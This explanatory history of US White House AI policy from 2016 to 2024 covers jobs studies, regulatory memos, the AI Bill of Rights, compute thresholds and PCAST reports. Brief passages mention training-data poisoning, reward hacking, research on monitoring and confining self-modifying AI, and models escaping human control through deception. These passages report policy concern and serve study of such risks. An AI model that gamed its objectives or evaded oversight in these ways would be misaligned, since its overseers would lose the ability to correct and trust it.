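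A program that can find flaws for repair can also find them for attackers to exploit. The council expected AI to play a growing part in both offensive and defensive operations, but it wrote almost entirely about defense. It did not consider whether attackers or defenders would gain more from expertise becoming easier to obtain. It recommended that AI and cybersecurity specialists across government consult each other.

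AI systems themselves also need protection. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), which the National Science and Technology Council published alongside the main report, describes attackers who plant misleading examples in a program's training data, alter an object slightly so that a program no longer recognizes it, or wear prosthetics to fool facial recognition.

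### Autonomous weapons

The council treated weapons much as it treated cars, by starting from existing law. International humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The United States held that these principles applied to every weapon, autonomous or not. In United Nations talks that had begun in 2014, other governments wanted to discuss whether people would keep "meaningful human control" over decisions to kill. The council complained that nobody had defined that phrase.

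The Pentagon had already set its own rules for autonomous weapons in a directive of November 2012. Senior officials must approve any weapon that can select and attack targets with lethal force by itself, once before formal development and again before troops receive it. The directive requires rigorous testing of such weapons but neither bans nor encourages them. Reviewers face the same difficulty as the designers of the cleaning robot, because a battlefield presents many situations that the tests did not cover.

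The council recommended that the government complete a single policy on autonomous weapons for all its agencies. Officials from different agencies were already discussing one.

### Jobs

The council left most of the analysis of jobs to a second study, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which the White House published on 20 December. GeekWire, a technology news site, said it might be the Obama administration's last official word on AI. In the study's covering letter, Holdren, Smith and three other senior officials described general AI within 20 years as "unlikely". The wording in the October letter had been "very unlikely", and they did not explain the change.

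The president's Council of Economic Advisers relied on two estimates of how many jobs automation threatened over the next decade or two. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had asked AI experts which occupations machines could take over, and concluded that 47% of American jobs were at risk. Researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development looked at the tasks within each job and estimated that only 9% of jobs were at risk of disappearing completely, because most include some tasks that are hard to automate.

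The economists compared these figures with ordinary job turnover. Businesses that shrink or close eliminate about 6% of American jobs every three months, and other businesses usually create slightly more. A loss of 47% spread evenly over 20 years comes to about 0.6% every three months, which is a tenth of the normal rate, or a fifth if the loss took ten years.

But workers displaced by automation may have more trouble finding similar work, because machines can take over the same occupation everywhere. The economists cited research showing that people who lost their jobs in plant closures and similar events still earned at least 10% less than before, ten or more years later.

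They expected low-paid workers to suffer most. They wrote that automation would put pressure on 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, compared with 4% of those paying more than $40. However, the axis label on their chart gives these figures as the median probability of automation in each group, which is different from the share of jobs at risk, so the exact shares are doubtful. The pattern is probably sound, because the OECD researchers found a similar one for education, judging that 44% of workers without a high school diploma had highly automatable jobs, compared with only 1% of those with a bachelor's degree.

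The economists made their own estimate for driving jobs by multiplying the number of people in each occupation by the share of jobs that driverless vehicles might replace or greatly change. School bus drivers also look after children, so their share was low.

| Occupation | Jobs in May 2015 | Share threatened | Jobs threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678,280 | 80–100% | 1,343,000–1,678,000 |
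| Light truck and delivery drivers | 826,510 | 20–60% | 165,000–496,000 |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 505,560 | 30–40% | 152,000–202,000 |
| Self-employed drivers for ride services | 364,000 | 90–100% | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 60–100% | 109,000–181,000 |
| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 168,620 | 60–100% | 101,000–169,000 |
| Total | 3,723,930 | | 2.2–3.1 million |

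Heavy-truck driving accounts for more than half of the total at either end of the range, so the estimate depends heavily on the judgment that truck drivers do little besides drive. The estimate also leaves out any new jobs, and the economists warned that the changes could take years or decades. They expected automation to affect drivers sooner than housecleaners, because "clean the house" is a vaguer instruction than a destination and a set of traffic rules. They also expected people to keep an advantage in work that needs creativity, social skills, general knowledge or manual dexterity.

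The White House proposed investing in AI, educating and training people for new kinds of work, and supporting workers who lost their jobs. This support included stronger unemployment insurance and new wage insurance. In October, Popular Science's *The White House Sizes Up The Future Of Artificial Intelligence* had already questioned the emphasis on retraining. The job of identifying faces in photographs requires patience and a good memory, but building a program to do it takes years of study in computing.

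Officials wrote that most of their proposals would be important even without AI. The council had defended its policy on general AI in a similar way, but the argument is stronger for these proposals because better schools are useful whether or not AI automates truck driving.

### The research plan

The companion research plan came from a different group of officials, led by Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Jason Matheny, who directed the intelligence agencies' advanced research office. Federal agencies had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the group's task was to set priorities for such spending, particularly where companies were unlikely to invest. It chose seven:

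- long-term research
- cooperation between people and AI
- ethical, legal and social questions
- safety and security
- shared data for training and testing
- standards and benchmarks
- the supply of researchers

The safety chapter describes some of the long-term research that the main report had recommended only in general terms. Parker and Matheny's group wrote that AI might eventually rewrite its own software, and asked for four kinds of work to keep such a system safe: building monitors to check that its behavior still matched its designers' goals, finding ways to confine it during testing, studying how a machine could infer what its users value, and studying how to prove that its values would survive its own changes. This was a substantial research agenda for a government that expected general AI to be decades away, but the group's two formal recommendations concerned coordinating research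 and the supply of researchers.

### What the advice changed

Much of what followed the council's report would probably have happened without its recommendations. The council recommended that the White House publish the jobs study by the end of 2016, and the study came out on time. But Holdren and Smith had already announced the study in the letter at the front of the report. The AI subcommittee had ordered the research plan in June, four months before the plan and the council's report appeared.

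In transport, too, the council mostly endorsed work in progress. The drone rule had taken effect six weeks earlier. On 20 September, the Department of Transportation had issued its policy on automated vehicles, which included a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers and a model policy for states. The department already planned regular updates, and the council advised it to "continue". It released further guidance, AV 3.0, in 2018, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018). This is evidence that the policy outlasted Obama's presidency, but it doesn't show that the council influenced it.

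The research plan had the clearest effect. It pointed out that no group of officials was responsible for coordinating AI research across agencies. The Trump administration approved such a group on 27 June 2018, and NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, announced that this carried out a recommendation of the 2016 plan. The Select Committee on AI, a new panel of senior research officials, kept all seven of the plan's priorities when it revised the plan in 2019, and added an eighth. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) still includes text from 2016. A research plan may survive a change of president more easily than other advice, because agencies divide up their research budgets every year and can reuse most of an old list of priorities.

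### What lapsed in January 2017

Obama left office a month after the White House published the jobs study. Changes such as wage insurance needed money from Congress, and the officials who had proposed them had no time to seek it. They described the economic effects of automation as a challenge for "the next Administration and its successors".

The White House also lost much of its capacity to follow AI. In May 2018, 16 months into Donald Trump's presidency, OSTP still had no director, as The Next Web (2018) noted in a mocking article about the new select committee. Defense One's *Here’s What the White House’s AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018) reported that when the committee first met in June, it made the subcommittee on machine learning and AI its "operations and implementation arm". Obama's advisers had asked this subcommittee to brief senior officials on milestones. NITRD described it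 that month as "recently reconstituted", which suggests it had been inactive for at least part of the previous 17 months.

No milestone report appears to have become public under either president. The council had asked the subcommittee only to consider informing the public, so its members may have briefed senior officials in private.

The Trump administration's documents point to a different purpose. The National Science and Technology Council chartered the select committee to make federal AI research more effective and productive. At the committee's second meeting, in November 2018, members discussed how to track whether agencies were carrying out the research plan, and OSTP's account of the meeting does not mention milestones. NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* describes research that agencies had funded. Officials could learn from such records what the government was paying for, but not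 whether general AI was getting closer, especially when companies were doing much of the important work.

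## Two White House approaches to specialized AI, 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, two administrations gave different advice on the risks of specialized AI. Under Donald Trump, the White House told regulators to avoid writing new rules unless they could show a need. Under Joe Biden, OSTP described the protections people should have whenever software affects their rights or opportunities. Neither approach placed new legal duties on private companies.

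### The 2019 order on AI leadership

Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 February 2019. It made the NSTC's Select Committee on AI the coordinator of a new American AI Initiative. The order is mostly about keeping the United States ahead of other countries, and it does not mention general AI. Agencies had to treat AI as a priority in their research budgets, give outside researchers more access to federal data, and favor AI in existing fellowships. The order also calls for protecting civil liberties and privacy.

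OSTP had a role in both research spending and regulation. Agencies had to report their AI research plans to the directors of OSTP and OMB. The order also gave OMB's director 180 days to write a memo on regulating AI, in coordination with OSTP's director and two other White House officials. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had the same 180 days to plan the government's work on technical standards, and it finished a day early. OMB published a draft memo in January 2020 and the final version, M-21-06, on 17 November 2020, 15 months late and two weeks after Trump lost the election.

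### Whether the memo covers general AI

Russell Vought, OMB's director, addressed *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020) to every federal agency, including independent regulators. The memo covers AI that people outside the federal government develop and use. It "focuses on" narrow AI, which learns from data to perform "domain-specific or specialized tasks".

Vought's January draft had explicitly put "strong" or "general" AI "beyond the scope" of the memo and called such systems "more theoretical". It described them as AI that might be conscious, could match people at a wide variety of tasks, or could improve its own general abilities. The final memo omits this passage without explanation, so it leaves out general AI only through its choice of focus. The legal definition of AI it uses includes systems "designed to think or act like a human", which could also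 cover general AI.

The memo gave agencies no instructions about general AI. They had to send OMB plans listing their legal powers over AI, the barriers that companies faced and any rules they were considering. They did not have to say what they would do if a single system could perform many people's jobs. This omission mattered little if general AI was decades away, as Barack Obama's advisers had estimated in 2016. But the memo was also poorly suited to AI that was neither specialized nor fully general. OpenAI released ChatGPT two years after the memo, and a chatbot that drafts contracts, explains symptoms and writes software does not belong to one industry or one regulator.

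One passage in the memo's technical appendix applies to general AI as much as to a loan program. Vought warned that an AI system's pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". He thought existing ways of managing risk would still be useful, because people already take similar risks when they delegate decisions to one another.

### The case an agency had to make for a new rule

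Vought told agencies to avoid any action that would "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". They should not hold AI to an "impossibly high standard", and should consider a new regulation only after deciding that it was necessary. He gave them ten principles to apply:

- public trust, which reliable AI can earn
- public participation in making rules
- scientific integrity, including a clear statement of why a rule is needed
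- risk assessment, which accepts some risks and does not try to remove them all
- benefits and costs, compared with those of the system that AI would replace
- flexibility, with rules about performance in place of technical designs
- fairness and non-discrimination
- disclosure and transparency
- safety and security
- coordination between agencies

The 2016 advisers had also wanted regulators to start from existing rules and account for the risks that AI removes. Vought went further, writing that if an AI product lowers a risk people would otherwise face, regulations "presumably should permit" it. Agencies that saw a problem could choose something milder than a rule, such as guidance, voluntary industry standards, or a pilot program that exempts a company from some regulations while officials collect data. They could also use their powers against inconsistent or burdensome state laws that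 prevented a national market.

### OSTP's Blueprint

In October 2021, OSTP announced that it would develop "a bill of rights for an AI-powered world". It spent a year holding panel discussions and public listening sessions, and it took written comments through a formal request for information and by email. OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) came out on 4 October 2022, with five principles:

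- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should test a system before release, monitor it afterward, and be prepared to withdraw it.
- **Protection from algorithmic discrimination.** Developers and users should look for unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people, and reduce them.
- **Data privacy.** A system should collect only the data it strictly needs, and people should have a say in how others use it.
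- **Notice and explanation.** People should know when a system is helping to make a decision about them, and why it came out as it did.
- **Human alternatives.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach someone who can correct a mistake.

A technical companion explains how to put each principle into practice. The Blueprint applies to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities, or access to important services such as health care. Because this test depends on a system's effects, it does not distinguish between specialized and general AI. It covers a simple formula that decides who gets a mortgage, but not a strong chess program. None of the five principles deals specifically with general AI.

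The Blueprint's disclaimer describes it as "non-binding" and says it "does not constitute U.S. government policy". Even federal agencies did not have to follow it, and OSTP accepted that police and intelligence agencies might need exceptions, for example to protect their sources.

### Two of the failures it documents

Some of OSTP's examples concern software that worked badly. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) highlighted a program meant to warn hospitals which patients were likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program performed worse than intended and gave so many false warnings that it caused "alert fatigue". Busy nurses who get mostly false alarms may start to ignore them all, including the real ones, so a hospital could be worse off with the program than without it. Testing on real wards before release might have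 revealed these problems.

Another health program predicted its target well, but the target was a poor measure of medical need. The White House's *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections*, a chapter of the companion, describes how the program chose patients for early help by predicting their medical needs from the cost of their past care. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes, but one has had $8,000 of treatment and the other, who lives far from a clinic, has had $5,000. The program would rank the second person as healthier. Black patients generally had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on white patients who were just as ill, and the program gave them lower scores. Researchers reduced the bias by changing what the program predicted, for example to the number of active chronic conditions.

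These cases prove that such failures happen, but they don't show how common the failures are or whether doctors would have made fewer mistakes without the software, which is the comparison Vought had asked agencies to make.

### A hiring program under both documents

The White House also described a hiring program that learned from the records of a company's employees, most of whom were men. The program marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The example came from a 2018 Reuters report about a tool that Amazon built and later abandoned. The table shows how the advice in each document would apply to a similar program.

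| | M-21-06 (2020) | Blueprint (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Agencies that regulate employers | The developer and the employer |
| First step | Check whether existing law already deals with the problem | Examine the training data and test for bias before anyone uses the program |
| Point of comparison | The recruiters whom the program would replace | Equal treatment of men and women, and other programs with smaller disparities |
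| What applicants learn | Whatever an agency decides to require, if existing rules are insufficient | That the company uses the program, and how it affected their result |
| If bias remains | Weigh a new rule against guidance, pilots and voluntary standards | Reduce the bias, or reconsider using the program |

Under the Blueprint, the developer could not solve the problem just by deleting the word "women's". The program might still learn to mark down graduates of women's colleges, because the college is a proxy that indirectly reveals an applicant's sex. The White House told developers to test for such proxies and remove them where they could. It gave a similar example from lending, in which a program was much more likely to charge graduates of historically Black colleges more to refinance a student loan, even after accounting for other credit-related factors. A company needs to know applicants'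 sex or race to run these tests, but it should store that information separately from the data the program uses.

The documents would differ most on a program that is biased, but less biased than people. Suppose recruiters interview 15% of the men who apply and 10% of the women, and a program raises the women's figure to 12%. Under M-21-06, an agency should count the smaller gap as a benefit and would have reason to allow the program. Under the Blueprint, the employer should still record the remaining three-percentage-point gap, justify it, and look for a program that does better. Vought's approach gets the program into use sooner, while OSTP's keeps employers under pressure to reduce the gap further.

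### Is the memo too permissive?

Business groups liked the memo's approach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) praised the administration's leadership on AI, and the American Action Forum's *Comments regarding "Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications"* (2020) set out the advantages of "soft law", meaning guidance and voluntary standards that officials can revise quickly. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) later gave OSTP a fuller case for restraint, arguing that laws that apply to every technology already cover most harms from AI. An employer that rejects women for being women, for example, is breaking the law whether a manager or a program makes the choice. The center also argued that a premature rule can ban useful products and still miss the harmful ones, and that small firms have the most trouble paying for lawyers and paperwork.

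The Brookings commentary *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* approved of the final memo's attention to risk and its preference for separate rules for each industry. But it objected that the ten principles worked as a checklist that an agency had to complete before it could regulate. It also questioned whether existing law was enough, citing a new housing rule that it said made it impossible for people to prove that an algorithm had discriminated against them.

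Vought's memo does allow "narrowly tailored and evidence-based" regulations and tells agencies to consider discrimination, but the evidence may be hard to get. When a hiring program rejects a woman, she usually doesn't know that the employer used one, and she can't see how it scored the men. Without some duty to disclose, agencies may never collect the proof that the memo requires. EPIC (2020), a privacy group, had asked OMB to require transparency and ban secret profiling. In the final memo, OMB went a little further than in the draft by accepting that people may need disclosures to make informed decisions, but it left the matter to each agency.

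### Is the Blueprint too vague, or too burdensome?

At the launch, Alondra Nelson, a senior OSTP official, based her argument on specific harms. *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology* (Nelson, 2022) describes parents whom police jailed after facial recognition software misidentified them, and patients who missed a transplant because of a biased algorithm. A lawsuit cannot undo such harms, which is a good reason to test software before anyone relies on it. Developers are also better placed than users to find a pattern of errors.

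Critics from different sides thought the Blueprint was weak. The CHRO Association's *White House Issues "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* (2022), written for heads of personnel at large companies, said OSTP was "treading (very) lightly" and had retreated from its original promise of a bill of rights. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union called the principles important but wanted no "loopholes or carve-outs", according to The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*. The Blueprint left many openings for them, such as calling for public reporting only "whenever possible" under all five principles.

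The opposite worry is that following the whole document would be a lot of work for a company. It would need to consult the affected communities, test for disparities among many groups, let outsiders evaluate the system and publish an assessment, possibly even for a simple scoring formula. OSTP answered that precautions should be in proportion to the possible harm. That is sensible, but a small firm would have to judge for itself how much testing was enough, whereas Vought at least told agencies to estimate costs and benefits in money where they could.

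The charge of vagueness is easier to answer. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared the Blueprint with OMB's 2024 rules for the government's own use of AI and found some identical sentences. Officials could hardly have copied advice into binding rules if it had been too vague to follow. Sorelle Friedler helped write the Blueprint and so has an interest in its success, but anyone can check the matching passages.

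### What agencies did

Agencies did little in response to the 2020 memo, which required plans by 17 May 2021, four months after Trump left office. The Center for American Progress' *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that only the Department of Health and Human Services appeared to have answered in detail. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021) is a single sentence stating that the department "has no information" in response. Brookings had hoped that Biden's appointees would use the plans to prepare better regulations, but the new administration had little reason to enforce its predecessor's deadline.

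The Blueprint had more effect, though mostly within government. Federal News Network's *White House AI 'Bill of Rights' sets higher bar for agencies* reported that the Energy Department was about to release a guide to managing AI risks such as discrimination. OSTP had also helped publish an inventory of the government's unclassified uses of AI. Biden took a larger step in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which directed OMB to base binding rules for agencies partly on the Blueprint. OMB's rules, issued in March 2024 as memo M-24-10, required agencies to test any AI that affected people's rights or safety, watch for discrimination, and tell people when the AI contributed to a decision against them. Agencies generally had to stop using any system that did not comply by 1 December 2024.

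### What remains in force in 2026

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in April OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. The administration presented this as relief from "onerous rules", a phrase Brookings' *Five points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* quotes from its AI Action Plan. Friedler and Selbst found more continuity than this suggests. Agencies must still test high-impact AI before use, monitor it, offer people a way to appeal, and stop using a system that falls short. But they no longer have to notify people harmed by a decision or let them opt out, and the memo drops the separate duty to monitor for discrimination. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind* objected to the loss of explicit civil rights language.

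Under these rules, a federal agency that used a hiring program with a significant effect on applicants' civil rights would have to test the program, but it could reject an applicant without telling them that AI was involved. The rules don't apply to private employers. OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* is now available only on an archived website, under a notice that the material is "frozen in time".

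Trump's first-term orders have lasted longer. No later president appears to have revoked Executive Order 13859. In December 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set principles for the government's own use of AI, a subject M-21-06 had left out. Biden kept that order, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still cites it as a reason agencies must list their uses of AI every year.

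M-21-06 does not appear to have been replaced either, and its approach is once again White House policy. In September 2025, OSTP (2025) asked the public to identify federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. In a speech that Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026) reported, OSTP director Michael Kratsios traced the administration's strategy back to the 2019 order and complained that state AI laws cost small businesses the most. But the White House also considers some new laws necessary. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026), five of the seven parts of its March 2026 legislative framework call for new federal action, on subjects including child safety and fraud.

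## Advice to President Biden after ChatGPT, 2023 and 2024

In 2016, Barack Obama's advisers thought general AI was decades away, largely because each AI program did only one kind of task. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months people were using the same chatbot to write computer code, draft letters and explain medical tests. This weakened the main reason for the 2016 estimate, although ChatGPT was not general AI, since it invented facts and made mistakes that no adult would make. Joe Biden's advisers do not appear to have published a new estimate in the two years after its release.

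### PCAST's working group on generative AI

In May 2023, PCAST set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text, pictures or other material on request. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Laura Greene, a physicist at Florida State University, led the group. Four of the other seven members worked at Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD and Google Cloud. They knew the technology well, but their employers all sell AI or the chips that run it, and so had an interest in the advice.

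PCAST (2023) gave the group a broad task, to assess the main opportunities and risks and recommend what the president should do. It also invited the public to send in ideas by 1 August, in no more than five pages. Its announcement mentioned bias, privacy and intellectual property, but all five of its questions were about deception:

- How can people get trustworthy information, and check where a picture or recording came from?
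- What should be done about malicious actors who use AI to manipulate citizens' beliefs?
- Which technologies and policies could detect and counter AI-generated disinformation?
- How can the public still reach elected representatives through AI-generated noise?
- How can everyone, including political and scientific leaders, learn to spot fakes?

These questions were sensible, because a presidential election was 18 months away and existing models could already produce convincing lies. But none of the questions was about general AI or existential risk, the risk that something will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. *PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input*, a post on an online forum, said the group did not seem to be specifically about existential risk, "but maybe it will come up?" It also quoted a statement that disinformation was only the group's initial focus.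 On 30 May, leaders of companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned that AI might one day threaten humanity's existence, according to Healthcare IT News' *Biden Administration calls for feedback on AI safety, R&D*.

### What PCAST heard in public

PCAST questioned six experts in San Diego on 19 May. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser and one of PCAST's three co-chairs, missed the meeting because she was at a summit in Japan. The minutes, *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023), summarize each talk but leave out the members' questions and the experts' answers.

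Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, had tested whether AI could mislead voters and politicians. In her experiments, most people could not tell AI-generated text from human writing. They trusted a story because it contained specific details and quotations, which a model can easily make up. Her team also trained an earlier version of ChatGPT on students' advocacy letters and sent its output to members of Congress and 7,200 state legislators. Few replied. Kreps worried that people might eventually stop believing anything they read, and suggested that voters call their representatives instead of emailing.

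Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist at the University of Chicago, raised the problem that no one test could cover everything a chatbot does. The makers of a program that predicts one thing, such as whether a patient will develop sepsis, can test it by comparing its predictions with what happened. But a single chatbot could write a mock Bible verse, help cancel a subscription and produce computer code. Mullainathan wanted research on how to evaluate such models and recognize when they were failing. The problem was new to the government's advisers, because the White House's earlier advice had mostly assumed that a tester would know what a system was for.

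The minutes contain less about longer-term risk. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, blamed automation for much of the stagnation in American wages since about 1980, because it had removed tasks without creating new ones for the workers it displaced. He preferred AI that complements human skills, but thought the industry was heading toward machines that are smarter and more powerful than most people. He thought only a "significant regulatory shock" would change its course.

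Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke to PCAST eleven days before he signed the warning about human extinction. The minutes of his talk cover the board game Go, protein structures and the need to use AI responsibly, but not general AI. Members may have asked him about general AI in the unrecorded discussion.

### Existential risk in the 2023 research plan

The National Science and Technology Council published its updated plan for federal AI research in the same month. Prabhakar chaired the committee responsible for the plan, and 27 officials wrote it, ten of them from NIST. In the safety chapter, the council listed "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" among long-term risks. It thought general AI might come from self-modifying software "or other means".

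The same paragraph covers two other long-term risks. One is that society's deep dependence on AI could cause large-scale harm that nobody can now predict. The other is "specification gaming", or reward hacking, in which a system meets a numerical target without doing the intended task. The officials wrote that all these risks were hard to quantify and needed more research, and they gave no date or probability for any of them.

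The 2016 advisers had also accepted that people might lose control of very capable machines, and the research plan they published that year called for work on AI that rewrites itself. But they argued that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not such fears were justified. In 2023 the NSTC dropped that argument and treated existential risk as a subject for federal research in its own right. The change was real but small, because the paragraph didn't assign the research to an agency or specify how much to spend on it.

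In the plan, the officials also encouraged progress toward more general systems, writing that most research had concentrated on individual tasks and that more work was needed to achieve "the vision of general-purpose AI". This was not necessarily a call to build general AI, but another chapter described an unmeasured existential risk, and it is odd that the plan did not discuss whether broader systems might bring that risk closer.

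Timing may be part of the explanation, since OSTP had asked for public comments on the plan in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out. It received just over 60. The officials later added a passage on OpenAI's GPT-4, whose skills they thought "might begin to resemble intelligence within certain domains". They left regulation to other documents, including the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The National Science and Technology Council still had a subcommittee assigned to watch for milestones, as it had in 2016.

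### Who shaped Biden's executive order

PCAST had opportunities to influence Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Its members discussed a meeting with him on 4 April that year, and a photograph published with *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research* (McKenzie, 2024) shows them briefing him on AI in September. Prabhakar later noted that PCAST had met the president in 2023 to discuss how AI was transforming research. Neither set of published minutes shows PCAST proposing any of the order's rules.

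*Executive Order 14110* (2023), printed in the Federal Register, shows more clearly who was in charge. The president's deputy chief of staff for policy, Bruce Reed, chaired a new White House AI Council, and Prabhakar was one of its many members. Biden told the secretary of commerce to consult the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence, and then decide which models companies should report. OSTP received narrower technical jobs, most importantly designing a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA. PCAST had 180 days to write a report on AI in research.

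The science adviser contributed to the order and carried out parts of it, but the political staff coordinated the work, and the Commerce Department was mainly responsible for the most powerful models. Two days after Biden signed the order, the department announced a centre to test those models.

### The two computing thresholds

The order was meant to catch models that could pose a serious danger to national security, for example by helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or escaping human control through deception. The last risk is usually associated with general AI, and Biden's staff had included it in a legal definition even though PCAST had not asked the public about it.

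Because nobody can measure these dangers before a model exists, the order used the amount of computing that went into training as a substitute until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition. A company had to report a model if training took more than 10^26 operations (simple calculations), or more than 10^23 if it trained the model primarily on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. The company had to tell the government how it was protecting the training process, who held the finished model and how the model performed in safety tests, but it did not need permission to continue.

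The order also required companies to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. The table shows how long such a cluster would take to reach each threshold. Training never uses a cluster's full capacity, so the last column assumes 40% utilization.

| Model | Threshold | Time at full capacity | Time at 40% of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model | 10^26 operations | 11.6 days | 29 days |
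| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 operations | 17 minutes | 42 minutes |

If the government is equally worried by a model at either threshold, it is treating each operation used to train a biological model as a thousand times riskier than one used to train a chatbot. A company that used 2 × 10^23 operations to train a model of virus genomes would have to report it, but a company that used 250 times as many, or 5 × 10^25, to train a chatbot would not.

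There is good reason to treat this kind of specialized AI more strictly than a chatbot. A biological model's training data is nearly all about genes and proteins, while a chatbot's covers everything people write about. Anima Anandkumar of the California Institute of Technology had described one such biological model at the PCAST session. Her team trained it on the genomes of all known viruses and bacteria, then on COVID-19 variants from the first year of the pandemic. It predicted the later delta and omicron variants and generated others that had not yet appeared. Such predictions can help people design vaccines in advance, but they might also interest someone who wanted to start an outbreak.

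However, the order does not explain either number, so the factor of a thousand is not a measurement of danger. Each threshold may have been set near or above the largest models of its type, and biological models were much smaller. The word "primarily" also left a gap. If a company trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and used 30% of them on biological sequences, it would not have to report the model under either rule, even though the 1.5 × 10^25 operations used on biology would be 150 times the biological threshold.

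### Is computing a good measure of risk?

Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, well below the threshold. PCAST's 2024 report on AI in research supports Hooker's point by citing small language models that sometimes matched the largest ones at much lower cost. Companies can also improve a model after training, for example by giving it more time to work on each question.

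AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a more limited use of thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They see the amount of computing used to train a model as a first filter, which picks out models for closer examination to determine how dangerous they are. This measure suits the purpose because a company can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it fairly easily. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, which can't afford such large training runs.

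This defence works for most of what the order did. A company that reports a harmless model loses some staff time, and the government learns about the most expensive projects early. But a filter is useful only if it catches most of the dangerous models, so officials would have had to revise the thresholds regularly as training became more efficient. The order required the Commerce Department to do this, but it was in force for less than 15 months.

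### PCAST's report on AI in science

The working group answered the president's request in PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024). By then the group had a tenth member, from the manufacturer 3M. The report describes enthusiastically how AI can screen possible drugs, improve weather forecasts, design chips or run virtual experiments on cells. It has five findings, each with a recommendation.

| Finding | Recommendation |
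|---|---|
| Many researchers lack access to advanced models | Expand the National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing, data and models |
| Advanced research needs high-quality data | Give approved researchers secure access to more federal data |
| AI creates openings for universities, companies and agencies to work together | Fund basic and applied research that crosses these boundaries |
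| Without proper tests and safeguards, AI can produce unreliable results that harm a field | Consider requiring scientists who receive federal money to plan for responsible use |
| People and AI work best together | Experiment with AI assistants in research, without trying to automate as much as possible |

The first recommendation was the most expensive. An earlier task force had estimated that the shared resource would need about $500 million a year for six years, or $3 billion in total. It had started as a pilot in January 2024 without dedicated funding from Congress. On 6 May, officials celebrated both the report and the pilot's first awards, according to the White House's *Readout OSTP NSF PCAST Event on Opportunities at the AI Research Frontier* (2024).

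Most of the risks PCAST discussed were risks to science. A model can produce false statements that sound confident or reproduce bias in its data, and unlabelled synthetic data can contaminate later studies. The report also warns that AI could help someone create a new toxin or make a disease more virulent, and calls for screening, monitoring and a quick response to misuse. But in general, PCAST thought the greater risk was that the United States would fail to lead in developing AI.

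PCAST came closest to giving a timeline when it wrote that using generative AI to fully replace humans in real work was "still largely in the realm of the far future". It gave no date or source for this claim. It also considered human supervision of automated laboratories "essential and highly desirable for decades to come", which mixes a prediction with a preference, since people might want to supervise a laboratory long after it could run without them.

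PCAST argued for the prediction on the grounds that existing models were unreliable, weak at creative and strategic thinking, and needed far more data than a person to learn. This was a reasonable description of AI in early 2024, but it doesn't show how long the weaknesses would last, and PCAST itself wrote that it was hard to predict how and when AI would change scientific work. The 2016 advisers had made a similar leap from the limits of existing programs to a forecast of decades.

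### An hour of debate and a unanimous vote

All 28 members met online on 23 April 2024 to consider the report. According to PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), the meeting lasted an hour, including the presentation. Members mostly discussed how to make the recommendations work. William Dally of Nvidia called for immediate funding of the research resource and pointed out that India had just announced $1.2 billion for a similar purpose. Dally was probably right about the shortage, although Nvidia sells chips for such projects.

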